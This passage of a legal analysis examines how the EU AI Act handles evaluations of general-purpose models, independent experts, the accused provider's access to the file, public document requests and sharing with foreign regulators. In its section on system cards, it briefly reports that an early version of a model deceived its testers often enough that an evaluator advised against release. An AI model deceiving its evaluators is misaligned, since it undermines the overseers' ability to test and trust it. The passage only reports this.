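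CCIA Europe, a trade association of computer and internet companies, called the access "unlimited and thereby clearly disproportionate" in its response, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). It wanted programming interfaces to be the normal method and anything deeper to be a last resort. The final text does not rank the methods, but it does require access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. A company could therefore argue, for example, that the Commission doesn't need the weights to find out whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb.

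The rules do not specify where the weights must stay during an evaluation. The Commission has to set the conditions of access in each decision, so it could let evaluators work on the developer's servers or ask for a copy. A copy on the Commission's servers would probably be the most valuable thing the AI Office held, which would make it a likely target for foreign intelligence services.

The Commission may also require the provider to disable logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. Otherwise the Californian developer could read the test questions in its server logs. Uuk welcomed this power, but CCIA Europe objected that developers need logs to meet their cybersecurity duty under Article 55. Both are right, and a log kept by the Commission would have partly met both concerns, but the rules do not require one.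 If something leaked during an evaluation, the developer might have no record of what the evaluators copied, which it would need as evidence to win damages.

### Outside experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can recruit them through an open call, keep a standing list of suitable people, hire them through a public tender, or appoint members of its Scientific Panel directly.

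Experts must be independent of AI providers throughout their appointment, and each must file a declaration of interests. When judging a candidate's independence, the Commission considers any ownership, management, staff or resources shared with a provider, contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and earlier appointments as an evaluator. None of these automatically disqualifies a candidate.

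Uuk had asked for stricter rules that would have barred evaluators from having current ties to any provider, including research funding or computing access, and from working for one for 12 months afterwards. The final text includes the declaration of interests and lets the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt. Uuk had requested both in some form. The text contains no rule on later employment, so an evaluator could spend a month inside the Californian developer's systems and join a rival the next month. Only the duty of secrecy would protect what the evaluator had learned.

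Experts have a comprehensive duty of confidentiality. They must comply with Article 339 of the Treaty and Article 78 of the AI Act, including its rules on cybersecurity and data deletion. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has, or has access to, information security protocols. There is no minimum standard for these protocols, but an expert who fails to protect confidential information can lose the appointment.

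The provider can send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert, for example that the expert advises a competitor, but it has no veto. The Commission may dismiss the expert on this basis if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. Few objections will meet that standard, since a company rarely has full information about somebody else's contracts.

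### Can experts from outside the EU serve, and may they report home?

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 does not require evaluators to be EU citizens or to live in the EU. For the Scientific Panel, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of members to be nationals of an EU country or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The panel has 60 seats, so up to 12 members can be nationals of other countries. No more than three members may come from any one of the European countries covered by the quota, but other countries have no such limit, so in theory all 12 could be American. The quota depends on nationality, not residence, so a Greek citizen who works at a university in Boston counts towards the European share.

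Candidates for the scientific panel must declare their interests from the previous five years. The form in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) is mainly about companies, but it also covers unpaid posts in governmental bodies, participation in their decisions and research funding from them. Read literally, its question on employment covers paid work for commercial organisations but not for a foreign government agency. Such a job should still come up under the last question, which covers anything else that might undermine the candidate's independence. The job would not automatically exclude the candidate. The Commission would decide whether it was a conflict of interest, and could appoint the person but exclude them from certain tasks.

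No expert may pass confidential information to a foreign government, even their own. The secrecy rule for panel members has no exception for public authorities, and members must also follow the Commission's security rules for classified and sensitive information. Article 78(5) of the Act lets the Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, but an individual expert cannot rely on it.

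The duty of confidentiality would be harder to enforce against an expert who lives abroad. The Commission can dismiss a panel member who discloses information, but that does not undo the disclosure. The expert's own country may also demand the information. China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to support intelligence work, and an American court can order a witness to produce documents. EU law would probably not excuse an expert for complying with such a demand, so the expert would have to break either EU law or their own country's law.

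### The evaluation contractors

Foreign organisations already work for the AI Office. In 2025, the Commission invited bids for technical help with assessing general-purpose models. The tender was worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. The sixth is for software to test agents. Contractors on the five risk lots design new tests that only the Commission can use, and brief the AI Office on new models and incidents. On request, they also carry out complex evaluations, such as studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

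FAR.AI, a Californian non-profit, leads the group that won the lot on weapons. Its partners are SecureBio, from the US, and SaferAI, from France. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) also lists the British research organisation GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. The work will take three years. For the lot on sociotechnical risks, the AI Office selected Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped it prepare the Code of Practice.

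SecureBio (2026) described the award as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The EU's independence rules allow SecureBio to develop tests for both governments, because the rules concern ties to AI providers. SecureBio can lawfully offer CAISI its own tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test. But Article 78 would forbid it from telling CAISI how the Californian developer's model had performed in a confidential evaluation for the AI Office. There is no sign that SecureBio has shared such results.

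It is unclear how much of the companies' information these contractors see. They can design a test without reading a Model Report, and AI Office staff can run the finished test themselves. But a contractor who attacks a model on the Office's behalf needs access to the model, and would work faster with the developer's own list of known weaknesses. If the Commission appoints the contractor as an independent expert for an Article 92 evaluation, all the duties of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 apply. The group led by FAR.AI won its contract months before the Commission adopted those rules, so winning the tender does not by itself make a contractor an independent expert. A contractor who has not been appointed is bound by Article 78 and its contract.

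The Commission's standard service contract requires secrecy but makes an exception where the applicable law requires disclosure. An American contractor under a court order to disclose might try to use that exception. The argument would be weak if the contract includes the usual clause making EU and Belgian law govern it.

### What national authorities, the AI Board and the Scientific Panel may see

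The AI Board consists of one representative from each member state. The AI Office must consult it before evaluating a model under Article 92, and must inform it before acting on an alert from the Scientific Panel. The 27 governments will therefore usually know that an evaluation is coming and have some idea why. Neither implementing regulation gives the Board a right to read the provider's documents.

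A national authority can obtain more, but only for its own cases. Suppose the Spanish market surveillance authority is investigating the face-recognition tool built on the Californian developer's model and cannot get the information it needs about the model. It can ask the AI Office for that information under Article 75(3) of the Act, and the Office has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. The authority can also ask the Scientific Panel for help. The Commission then appoints a lead expert, called a rapporteur, and two other members as contributors.

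Most panel members never see a provider's documents. A rapporteur who needs some for a task can ask the AI Office to request them from the company, but only with the support of a third of the panel, which is 20 people when all 60 seats are filled. The Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, it gives access only to the rapporteur and the contributors, usually three experts in total, through a secure channel and for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use the information only for the stated purpose and explain how it will stay confidential. The Office can still refuse if it foresees a security risk. The Board receives regular reports on these requests and the Office's decisions.

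The Act also has an Advisory Forum, in which companies and civil society groups are represented. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that at the Forum's meeting on 16 November 2026, the AI Office gave an update on enforcement and an overview of AI capabilities and incidents. Attendees at such a briefing may learn which problems worry the Office without reading any files, even if it names no model.

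### How an accused provider gets access to the file

Suppose the Commission accuses the Californian developer of releasing its model with inadequate safeguards. The file contains the developer's own documents, a complaint from a Dutch start-up that builds on the model, test results from a French rival that the Commission used for comparison, and an outside expert's report. The developer cannot see the file while the Commission is still investigating. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, access works as follows:

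1. On request, the developer receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted. It might learn that the French rival's safeguards blocked more attacks, but not how they did so.
2. The Commission adopts a decision that sets out the terms of disclosure. Under these terms, a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read all the documents on the file without redactions. The developer hires these advisers and must give the Commission their names in advance. They read the documents electronically or at the Commission's premises.
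3. Within a week of getting access, the advisers can ask for a redacted version of a further document to show the developer, or ask the Commission to admit more advisers. The Commission agrees only in exceptional cases, when the developer could not defend itself properly otherwise. It first seeks the consent of whoever supplied the document, and decides itself if they refuse.
4. The developer replies to the findings in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission sets the deadline, which must be at least 21 days.

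The advisers cannot be employees of the developer, so its in-house lawyers never see the unredacted file. An adviser who joins the developer or another company in the same markets within three years of the investigation must confirm to the Commission that they no longer have access to the documents.

The rules do not prevent the developer from choosing an American law firm. Its lawyers may not show the documents to anyone who has not signed the terms of disclosure, so they cannot share them with a foreign government. They may use the documents only in the case or in related proceedings under the AI Act, so they cannot use the French rival's test results in a lawsuit in California. The rules set no penalty for an adviser who breaks the terms. A lawyer would risk professional discipline, but a technical expert might face milder consequences.

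In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from the named advisers, or redact part of it. It must find that the harm to the party that supplied the document would outweigh the document's importance for the defence. A list of the French rival's unrepaired security weaknesses could meet this test. Usable advice on growing a virus is less likely to meet it, because disclosure would mainly harm the public, not the company. To protect that advice, the Commission would have to rely on Article 78.

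The developer and its advisers have no right to see the internal documents or correspondence of the Commission, the Board, the Scientific Panel or national authorities. The exclusion also covers "other competent authorities", which the text does not limit to authorities in the EU. So the Commission could probably withhold any letters it had exchanged with a foreign regulator about the developer, unless it needed them to prove the infringement.

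### Disputes over what is confidential

Whoever supplied the documents redacts them first. The Commission can give the French rival a deadline to mark its secrets, justify each confidentiality claim, provide a redacted copy and briefly describe what it removed. If the rival does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

The Commission can also reject a confidentiality claim, or accept that the information is confidential but find an overriding interest in disclosing it. In either case it must tell the rival, which has one week to object. If the rival objects, the Commission may adopt a reasoned decision that sets a disclosure date at least one week after it notifies the rival. During that week, the rival can ask the EU's General Court to suspend the decision. A rival that doesn't object in time loses this chance.

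CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to extend the first week when many documents are in dispute. The final text lets the Commission extend time limits it has set itself if "the provider concerned" requests it. But the week for objections is fixed in the rules, and the French rival is not the provider under investigation, so it probably cannot count on an extension.

Companies that cooperate are in a slightly weaker position. Anyone who voluntarily supplies a document for a fining case agrees that others may get access to it under these rules. A cautious lawyer may now advise a company to wait for a formal request, which is a little awkward for the AI Office because it has relied heavily on voluntary cooperation.

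The Dutch start-up worries instead about retaliation. It depends on the Californian developer's model, and the developer could raise its prices or cut off the start-up's access. Uuk proposed that the Commission treat a complainant's identity as confidential by default. The final text has no such provision, so the start-up would have to argue that its name is confidential information.

### Which of the industry's objections did the Commission accept?

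The Commission consulted on the draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's summary, highlighted the short deadline for replying to preliminary findings, then at least 14 days. The table compares CCIA Europe's main objections with the final text.

| Objection to the draft | Final text | Met? |
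|---|---|---|
| Providers need four weeks to reply to findings, or two months in complex cases | At least 21 days, with extensions on reasoned request | Partly |
| The Commission should be able to waive the 50-page limit | 50 pages, annexes not counted | No |
| The one-week period for objecting to disclosure should be extendable | One week, with no clear right to an extension | No |
| Outsiders should see the file only on a need-to-know basis | Named outside advisers see all documents, with exceptional refusals | Mostly not |
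| Programming interfaces should be the preferred form of access | Access must be appropriate to the evaluation | Mostly not |
| The Commission should not be able to have logging disabled | The power remains, as far as the evaluation requires it | Mostly not |
| Providers should be able to suggest secure ways of sharing real-time data | The Commission may invite suggestions | Partly |
| Providers should be able to object to an expert | Reasoned observations, but no veto | Partly |
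| Experts' security protocols should be mandatory, with strict rules on deletion | The Commission assesses the protocols, experts must maintain them, and Article 78(2) requires deletion | Largely |
| One expert should not evaluate several competing providers | The Commission considers earlier appointments | Mostly not |
| Scientific Panel members should not carry out evaluations | The Commission may appoint them directly | No |
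| The power to order interim measures should go | The Commission may order them before opening a case | No |

The companies gained some time and better safeguards against unsuitable experts, but the Commission gave up little of its access to information. Some of the objections were weak, such as CCIA Europe's argument that the Act does not give the Scientific Panel the task of evaluating models. Article 92(2) expressly names the panel as a source of experts. The objection to interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, is stronger because an implementing regulation cannot add powers that the Act does not grant. A provider might therefore raise the point in court.

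### The draft for finished AI systems

The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office powers over finished AI systems, which need separate procedural rules. The Commission published a draft on 12 October and accepted comments until 9 November. The rules would apply to the Californian developer's chatbot, for example, and to systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission plans to adopt them by the end of the year.

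Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that companies would get access to the file only through outside advisers. If this summary is exact, the draft is stricter than the rules for models, which let the accused provider itself read redacted copies of the documents mentioned in the findings.

The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), dated 19 November, broadly supports the safeguards for access to the file and the limits on how long the Commission has to impose a fine. The institute asks for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information, much as Uuk did in April, and for equal treatment on time limits.

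If the Commission adopts the draft unchanged, an investigation into the chatbot and one into the underlying model could follow different rules. The developer's staff might be able to read a redacted test result in the model case, while only its outside advisers could read the same result in the chatbot case.

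## What can the public, and so any foreign government, obtain?

A foreign government can freely read what the Commission and the companies publish. The AI Act and the Code of Practice require several publications about general-purpose models. A 2001 EU regulation also lets people request documents that the Commission holds, such as the Californian developer's Model Report. Anything the Commission releases this way is open to everyone.

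### The list of models and the training summaries

Article 52(6), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52*, requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models while protecting intellectual property and business secrets. This protection may mainly affect when a model is listed, because the Californian developer must notify the Commission early and an immediate entry could reveal an unannounced product. The list could become long. In the statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, but they mentioned estimates of hundreds of models above the computing threshold within a few years. It is unclear whether the Commission had published a list by early December 2026.

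According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), every provider, including providers of open-source models, must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. Under the Commission's template of July 2025, developers list the main public datasets and, for text collected from the web, the largest 10% of the domains by volume. They do not have to disclose how they filtered or weighted the data, which is what a rival would most like to know. Some developers have published summaries, including the Swiss universities behind the open model Apertus, which released theirs with the model in September 2025. The AI Office's letters of August 2026 showed that other summaries are missing, though the developers of older models still have time to comply.

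Companies that build on a model can get more information by asking its provider. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* is a public web form for requesting model documentation. A foreign ministry that builds software on an OpenAI model could also submit the form, but the Act probably does not oblige OpenAI to answer a customer with no product in the EU.

### Public summaries of Frameworks and Model Reports

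The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, commits signatories to publishing summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports (safety chapter, Measure 10.2). The summary of a Model Report must describe, at a high level, the risk assessment results and the safety and security measures. The company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make those measures less effective if published.

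The promise applies only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The company makes the first judgement about whether publication is necessary, and could argue that it is not when the AI Office already has the full report. The better view is that publication is still necessary, because outside researchers can find mistakes that the Office's small staff would miss, and the Code asks signatories to interpret their commitments in light of the aim of reducing risk. The company also need not publish anything about a model that is at least as safe as a reference model that meets the Code's criteria. A provider that has not signed the Code has no such publication duty under EU law, though some US states require similar publications.

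The large developers already publish safety policies and "system cards", which are reports on a model's tests and safeguards published at release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, two months before the Code, so it is not strictly a summary under Measure 10.2, but it is the same kind of document.

| Subject | Full Model Report | Claude Opus 4 system card |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All relevant results, with methods, scoring and comparisons with humans where applicable | Many results, some with methods and comparisons with humans |
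| Samples | At least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant test | Excerpts that Anthropic chose |
| Safeguards | All safety measures and their limitations | A general description |
| Protection against theft | All security measures, and the attackers they should stop | Little detail, with more in a separate public report |
| Outside evaluations | Available reports, as far as confidentiality allows | A summary of the findings of Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation |
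| Further development | Techniques planned for the next six months | Not covered |
| Research advances | New architectures or training methods that materially change the risks | Not covered |

The card is more than 100 pages long and quite frank. In a trial on planning a biological attack, people who used the model without safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Apollo Research advised against releasing an early version because it deceived its testers so often. A foreign government could therefore learn from public sources roughly how dangerous the company thought its model was, but not how to copy the model or get past its safeguards. It also could not check whether the excerpts were typical.

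### Public versions of decisions

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models does not require the Commission to publish decisions that fine providers. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 has no article on publication either, but it lets the Commission set a deadline for companies to mark the business secrets in a decision. This suggests that the Commission expects to show at least some decisions to others. As of early December 2026, it had imposed no such fines, so there were no decisions to publish.

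Public versions can take a long time to appear even when the law requires them, as the Digital Services Act (DSA) does for online platforms. The Commission issued its first DSA fine, €120 million against X, in a 181-page decision in December 2025. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision at the end of January, before the Commission had published it. The committee's release was the only public copy for nearly four months, until the Commission published the decision in May (MLex, *X's EU digital services law fine decision published*, 2026).

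### Who may request a document?

Regulation 1049/2001 gives a right of access to EU citizens, wherever they live, and to people who live in the EU and organisations with a registered office there. The institutions may grant access to others but do not have to. The European Commission (2024) rewrote its detailed rules in December of that year and defined an applicant as a person or organisation with a right of access. Applicants must give their name, country of residence and postal address, or the Commission will not process the request.

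A US government agency is therefore not entitled to ask for the Californian developer's Model Report, but any EU citizen or European law firm could apply on its behalf without giving reasons. The developer would not find out who was behind the request, because the Commission must not reveal the applicant's identity if it consults the developer about a document.

A foreign organisation can seek EU documents through someone in Europe, as an American newspaper has done. Matina Stevi, a *New York Times* journalist living in Brussels, asked for text messages between the Commission's president and the head of Pfizer. The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Grand Chamber)* (2025) names both Stevi and The New York Times Company, of New York, as applicants, and they won. Organisations without such a link have a harder time. Privacy International, a British campaign group, was refused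 merger documents and complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's administration. According to its *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*, the Ombudsman could not accept the complaint because the group is not based in the EU, though she opened an inquiry into the same issues on her own initiative.

The rule on what happens after a release matters more for foreign governments than the rule on applicants. A document released to one person becomes available to the public at large, and the Commission has to publish it online. It cannot give a Model Report to a trusted university and then refuse it to a Chinese ministry. The Commission therefore has to treat every request as a request for release to everyone, and it cannot use the regulation to share a document with only one friendly government.

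### How would the exceptions apply to a Model Report?

Suppose a Dutch journalist requests the Californian developer's report. The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can take another 15 if the request is complex. Normally it must examine the document itself and can withhold only the parts that fall under an exception. It must release the rest, so the journalist may receive a copy with many passages blacked out.

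The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would harm public security or international relations, however strong the public interest in the document. The samples in which the model gives usable advice on a dangerous virus fall under public security. The report would rarely fall under international relations, but letters about it between the AI Office and a foreign regulator might. The courts give the Commission wide discretion in applying these exceptions and look mainly for obvious errors, so a journalist would struggle to find out even what a foreign government had received.

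Other exceptions do not apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. These include the exceptions protecting commercial interests, which would cover the developer's six-month plans, and the purpose of investigations, which might cover passages that the AI Office is still questioning. An applicant must show specifically why the public needs the particular information, and a general appeal to transparency is not enough. In *X's DSA risk assessment*, a request filed publicly on the website AsktheEU, the applicant compared the platform's risk report to a health inspector's report on a restaurant. The comparison fits a model's test results fairly well, but it fits the model's training methods less well because diners do not usually need to know how their food was made.

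Commercial interests can also outweigh the public interest in disclosure after a careful review of the documents. In a case on the Critical Raw Materials Act, a mining law, the European Ombudsman's staff inspected the documents and found some information on a project's expected environmental and social effects. The Ombudsman still accepted the Commission's commercial grounds for refusing access.

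The energy figure in the developer's technical documentation might be easier to obtain, because EU law requires exceptions to disclosure to be read more narrowly for environmental information. Companies have resisted this kind of disclosure elsewhere. According to an investigation cited by Privacy International, Microsoft and a lobby group proposed a clause to keep the environmental performance of individual data centres secret, and the Commission copied it almost word for word.

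If the Commission is unsure whether an exception applies, it must consult the developer and give it at least five working days to answer. The Commission can release a passage over the developer's objection, but it must first wait ten working days, during which the developer can ask the General Court to stop the release.

### When does the Commission not have to look?

For some kinds of file, the courts let the Commission presume that disclosure would do harm. The Commission can then refuse the whole document without examining it or releasing a redacted copy. The Court of Justice accepted such a presumption in 2010 in *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (C-139/07 P), where a German glassmaker wanted documents from the Commission's review of state aid. The state aid rules did not give companies a right to see the file, and the Court reasoned that a general right of access would defeat those rules.

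*EnBW* (C-365/12 P, 2014) extended the reasoning to cartels. An energy company believed that a cartel had overcharged it for electrical equipment, and it wanted the Commission's file so that it could claim damages. Competition law gives mainly the accused companies access to the file, under strict conditions, and the Court held that the Commission may presume that wider disclosure would cause harm.

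The courts have also accepted presumptions for mergers, fraud investigations and the early stages of cases against member states. EU Law Analysis (2025), a blog by legal scholars, criticises this development for leaving a large part of the Commission's key activities outside public access. The headnote of the EU General Court's *Huhtamaki Holding Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), a case about tax agreements, describes the presumption as "not irrebuttable". An applicant can show that it does not cover a particular document, or that there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, but this is difficult to do without having seen the document.

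The courts have treated medicine files differently. In *PTC Therapeutics* (C-175/18 P, 2020), the European Medicines Agency wanted to release most of a clinical study report on a drug for a muscle disease, and the manufacturer argued that a general presumption protected the whole report. The Court of Justice ruled against the manufacturer. It held that an institution may rely on a presumption but does not have to, and that a company must explain specifically how disclosing each disputed passage would harm it.

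The judgments conflict less than their results suggest, because the authority wanted to refuse access in the cartel case and to publish in the medicine case. If the AI Office chose to release part of a Model Report, the developer could not block the release just by invoking a presumption, though it could still rely on the confidentiality duties in Article 78.

### Requests about the AI Act so far

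No dispute over access to a Model Report seems to have become public by early December 2026. The known requests concern how the rules were made. One applicant used AsktheEU to ask the AI Office for the names of the academics and other experts who had contributed to the Code without chairing its working groups.

Another request reached the European Ombudsman. According to the Ombudsman, a non-governmental organisation asked in April 2023 for all documents about the proposed AI Act that the Commission's trade department had sent or received. It got no answer, asked for a review in June, and was still waiting in August. By the time it complained to the Ombudsman in February 2024, the dispute was about parts of four documents. *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024), also from the Ombudsman, appears to cover the same complaint. The Commission then granted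 wider access, and the Ombudsman closed the case as settled in November 2024. This is encouraging for anyone interested in how the Act came about, but the case did not concern a company's safety file.

### The dispute over X's risk report

The closest precedent comes from the DSA, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and send the Commission a report. In September 2023, a journalist asked for X's first report. The Commission refused, at first only to protect X's commercial interests. In December it opened an investigation into X, and in June 2024 it confirmed its refusal, this time relying on a general presumption.

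According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, the Commission's case closely followed *Ilmenau* and *EnBW*. The Commission argued that the report had become part of an investigation file, that only the parties concerned have access to that file, and that the DSA requires professional secrecy. It also argued that if it released such reports, platforms and informants would trust it less and cooperate less.

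The Ombudsman's staff inspected the report, and the current Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, disagreed with the Commission. The DSA obliges platforms to publish their risk reports eventually, even during an investigation, so X could not expect the whole document to stay secret. X published a redacted version in November 2024, on the last permitted day. Anjinho also found it unlikely that disclosure would damage cooperation, since platforms must by law cooperate or risk fines.

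Some of the Commission's later arguments were weaker. It said that if it consulted X and got no reply, it would have to judge for itself which passages were sensitive. Anjinho replied that this reasoning would prevent the release of any document written by an outsider. The Commission also argued that the interest in scrutinising a platform's compliance was private. Anjinho rejected this in the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026), citing, among other things, how quickly new AI tools are appearing. The decision confirmed a finding of maladministration, but such findings are not binding, and the Commission had already declined to follow the recommendation.

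The Commission has also refused requests about other platforms. The journalist pointed to two similar refusals where there was no formal investigation, and AsktheEU's *Wikipedia DSA risk assessment* (2024) shows that the Commission refused to release Wikipedia's report. Wikipedia is run by a charity and has fewer commercial secrets than most platforms, so this refusal suggests that the Commission withheld the report more because of the type of document it was than because of what it contained.

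### Which line would a court follow for Model Reports?

The Commission's rules of December 2024 apply a presumption against disclosure to a list of files, including those from procedures under the DSA "and comparable administrative procedures". The list does not mention the AI Act, which had been in force for four months, but the Commission would probably treat its supervision of AI models as comparable. The rules also allow the presumption to be overcome only by an overriding public interest, which is stricter than the case law.

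The list cannot settle the matter, because the General Court has held in other cases that an institution cannot reduce its duties under Regulation 1049/2001 through its own rules. Privacy International also objects that no court had approved a presumption for the DSA when the Commission wrote it into the rules. Two cases challenging the list were pending in November 2025, one brought by De Capitani and others and one by the environmental group ClientEarth. Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025) reported that ClientEarth went to court in September 2025.

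A court would therefore look at the AI Act, where the Commission has a better case than it had over X. Anjinho relied mainly on the legal duty to publish risk reports, and the Act has no such duty for Model Reports. Measure 10.2 is voluntary and conditional, and it covers only a summary. The Act refers expressly to confidentiality for documents about models, and Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 gives access to the file only to an accused provider and its named advisers, much as competition law does. If the Commission had opened a fining case against the Californian developer, a court would probably follow *EnBW*.

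Most Model Reports are not part of any such case. The developer files one because it is releasing a product, so the report resembles the clinical study in *PTC Therapeutics* more than evidence against a cartel. The provisions on access to the file do not apply until the Commission has sent preliminary findings, so without a case, a journalist requesting the report would not be bypassing a special access regime. Once the developer has published a summary, it can hardly claim that every page of the full report is secret.

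On the other hand, the courts have accepted presumptions for preliminary inquiries into member states, before any formal proceedings, and a judge might well treat routine supervision of AI models the same way. The outcome for an ordinary Model Report is uncertain. I think the Commission is slightly more likely to win, though a judgment against its list of presumptions would change that.

### What would an applicant get, and when?

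Even without a presumption, the journalist would receive a document with the samples, security measures, known weaknesses of the safeguards and development plans blacked out. It would still contain general descriptions, perhaps some test scores, and the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Much of this would already be in the public summary. The reasons would be the most valuable part, because a developer can describe its conclusions in a summary without showing how it reached them.

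The wait would reduce the value further. The journalist who asked for X's report in September 2023 got the Ombudsman's final decision in May 2026 and still had only the version X had redacted. Developers now replace their leading models every few months, so a foreign government that relied on this route would probably be reading about a model its developer had already withdrawn.

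## When may the Commission give confidential information to a foreign authority?

The Commission must black out company secrets before it publishes a document, but it can sometimes send the complete document to a foreign government. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" where necessary and in accordance with international and trade agreements. The two sides must already have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality.

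Suppose criminals use the Californian developer's model to attack hospitals in France and Japan, and a Japanese regulator asks the AI Office for the incident reports and the Model Report. The Commission must meet all these conditions before sending either document. The arrangement is probably the hardest condition to meet, because the Commission cannot conclude one alone. The word "regulatory" is also a problem because it seems to exclude the foreign bodies that know most about advanced models.

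### How the wording changed

The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained the same power in Article 70(4). It allowed sharing only when necessary and under a confidentiality arrangement, but did not mention trade agreements.

The paragraph disappeared for a time while the member states were negotiating in the Council. The Council of the European Union's *Texte de compromis de la présidence* (2022), a working text by the French presidency, has only three paragraphs in Article 70. According to its cover note, deletions are struck through, but the fourth paragraph is missing altogether and the note doesn't explain why. The French presidency may have wanted to remove the power, or it may have left the paragraph out by accident.

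The trade condition came from Parliament. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2022), a draft compromise from October 2022, would have allowed sharing only where "strictly" necessary and in full compliance with any applicable international or trade agreements. The draft attributes the trade wording to two amendments from the European People's Party, the main centre-right group, and "strictly" to Parliament's lead negotiators. Parliament and the Council later provisionally agreed on the final wording, which keeps the trade condition in a slightly softer form and drops "strictly". Algolia's *Article 70* reproduces that text under its old article number.

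The dropped word matters because paragraph 2, which limits what authorities may request, still contains "strictly necessary". A court could infer that the legislators set a less strict test for sending information abroad than for collecting it, though that would be odd.

The history also helps explain why the paragraph fits general-purpose models badly. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on them, and no government had an AI safety institute until November 2023. The drafters were thinking of regulators that check finished products, and the later negotiators did not adapt the wording to the new chapter.

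### "May" and "where necessary"

Because the Commission "may" share, no foreign government has a right to a file, even after concluding an arrangement. The Commission can refuse because it distrusts the government, needs to keep the file secret for an investigation, or has too few staff to prepare the documents. It must also still protect the interests listed in paragraph 1, including public security. It could therefore send the Japanese regulator the analysis of the hospital attacks and withhold the samples on growing a virus.

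The Act does not state what a transfer must be necessary for. On a narrow reading, the AI Office must need the transfer for its own work, for example because only the Japanese regulator has the server logs that would explain the attacks. On a wider reading, it is enough that the Japanese regulator needs the file to protect people in Japan. The narrow reading fits better with paragraph 2, which requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The AI Office obtains a Model Report to enforce EU law. But paragraph 5 uses the word "exchange", and few governments would join an exchange that served only the EU. A court would probably accept a transfer that helps both sides, such as one that helps them find a fault in a model the developer sells in both places.

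Necessity also limits how much the Commission can send, since EU law requires every measure to be proportionate. The Japanese regulator may need to know how the attackers got round the safeguards, but not what the developer plans to build over the next six months, so a redacted copy may be enough.

The Commission will also find it hard to show that a transfer is necessary if the foreign authority can order the developer to hand over the same report. This is most likely when the company is in the authority's own territory. Although the Commission may want to please the US government more than any other, an American regulator with power over the Californian developer would therefore have a weaker case than a Japanese one.

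### Trade agreements and source code

The reference to international and trade agreements could mean that an agreement must provide for the transfer, or only that no agreement may forbid it. The second reading is better because the draft of October 2022 referred to agreements "that may apply", which implies that sometimes none would.

The agreements most likely to matter contain clauses on source code. Article 8.73 of the EU's trade agreement with Japan and Article 207 of its agreement with the UK forbid each side from requiring access to the source code of software owned by a person from the other side. Both make exceptions, such as for competition cases, and keep the general exceptions usual in trade agreements. The UK agreement also allows a regulatory body to require access for the public safety of users online, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

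These clauses restrict what a government may demand from a company. They do not mention what one government may pass to another, so their effect on Article 78(5) is mostly indirect:

- They protect only owners from the partner country. The Californian developer gains nothing from either agreement, even if the file goes to Tokyo or London.
- A British developer could argue that the AI Office had no right to demand its code in the first place, in which case there would be nothing to share. The Office would reply that it needed the code to protect the public.
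- If the Office did obtain the code under the British exception for public safety, it would have to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The Commission could argue that Article 78(5) authorises a transfer to, say, an American regulator. The British government could answer that the safeguard is worthless if the EU can authorise itself.

It is unclear whether the agreements' source code clauses cover a model's weights, because neither agreement defines "source code". The term normally means instructions written by programmers, whereas weights are numbers produced by training. A Model Report usually contains neither source code nor weights, so the clauses would seldom stop the Commission from sharing one.

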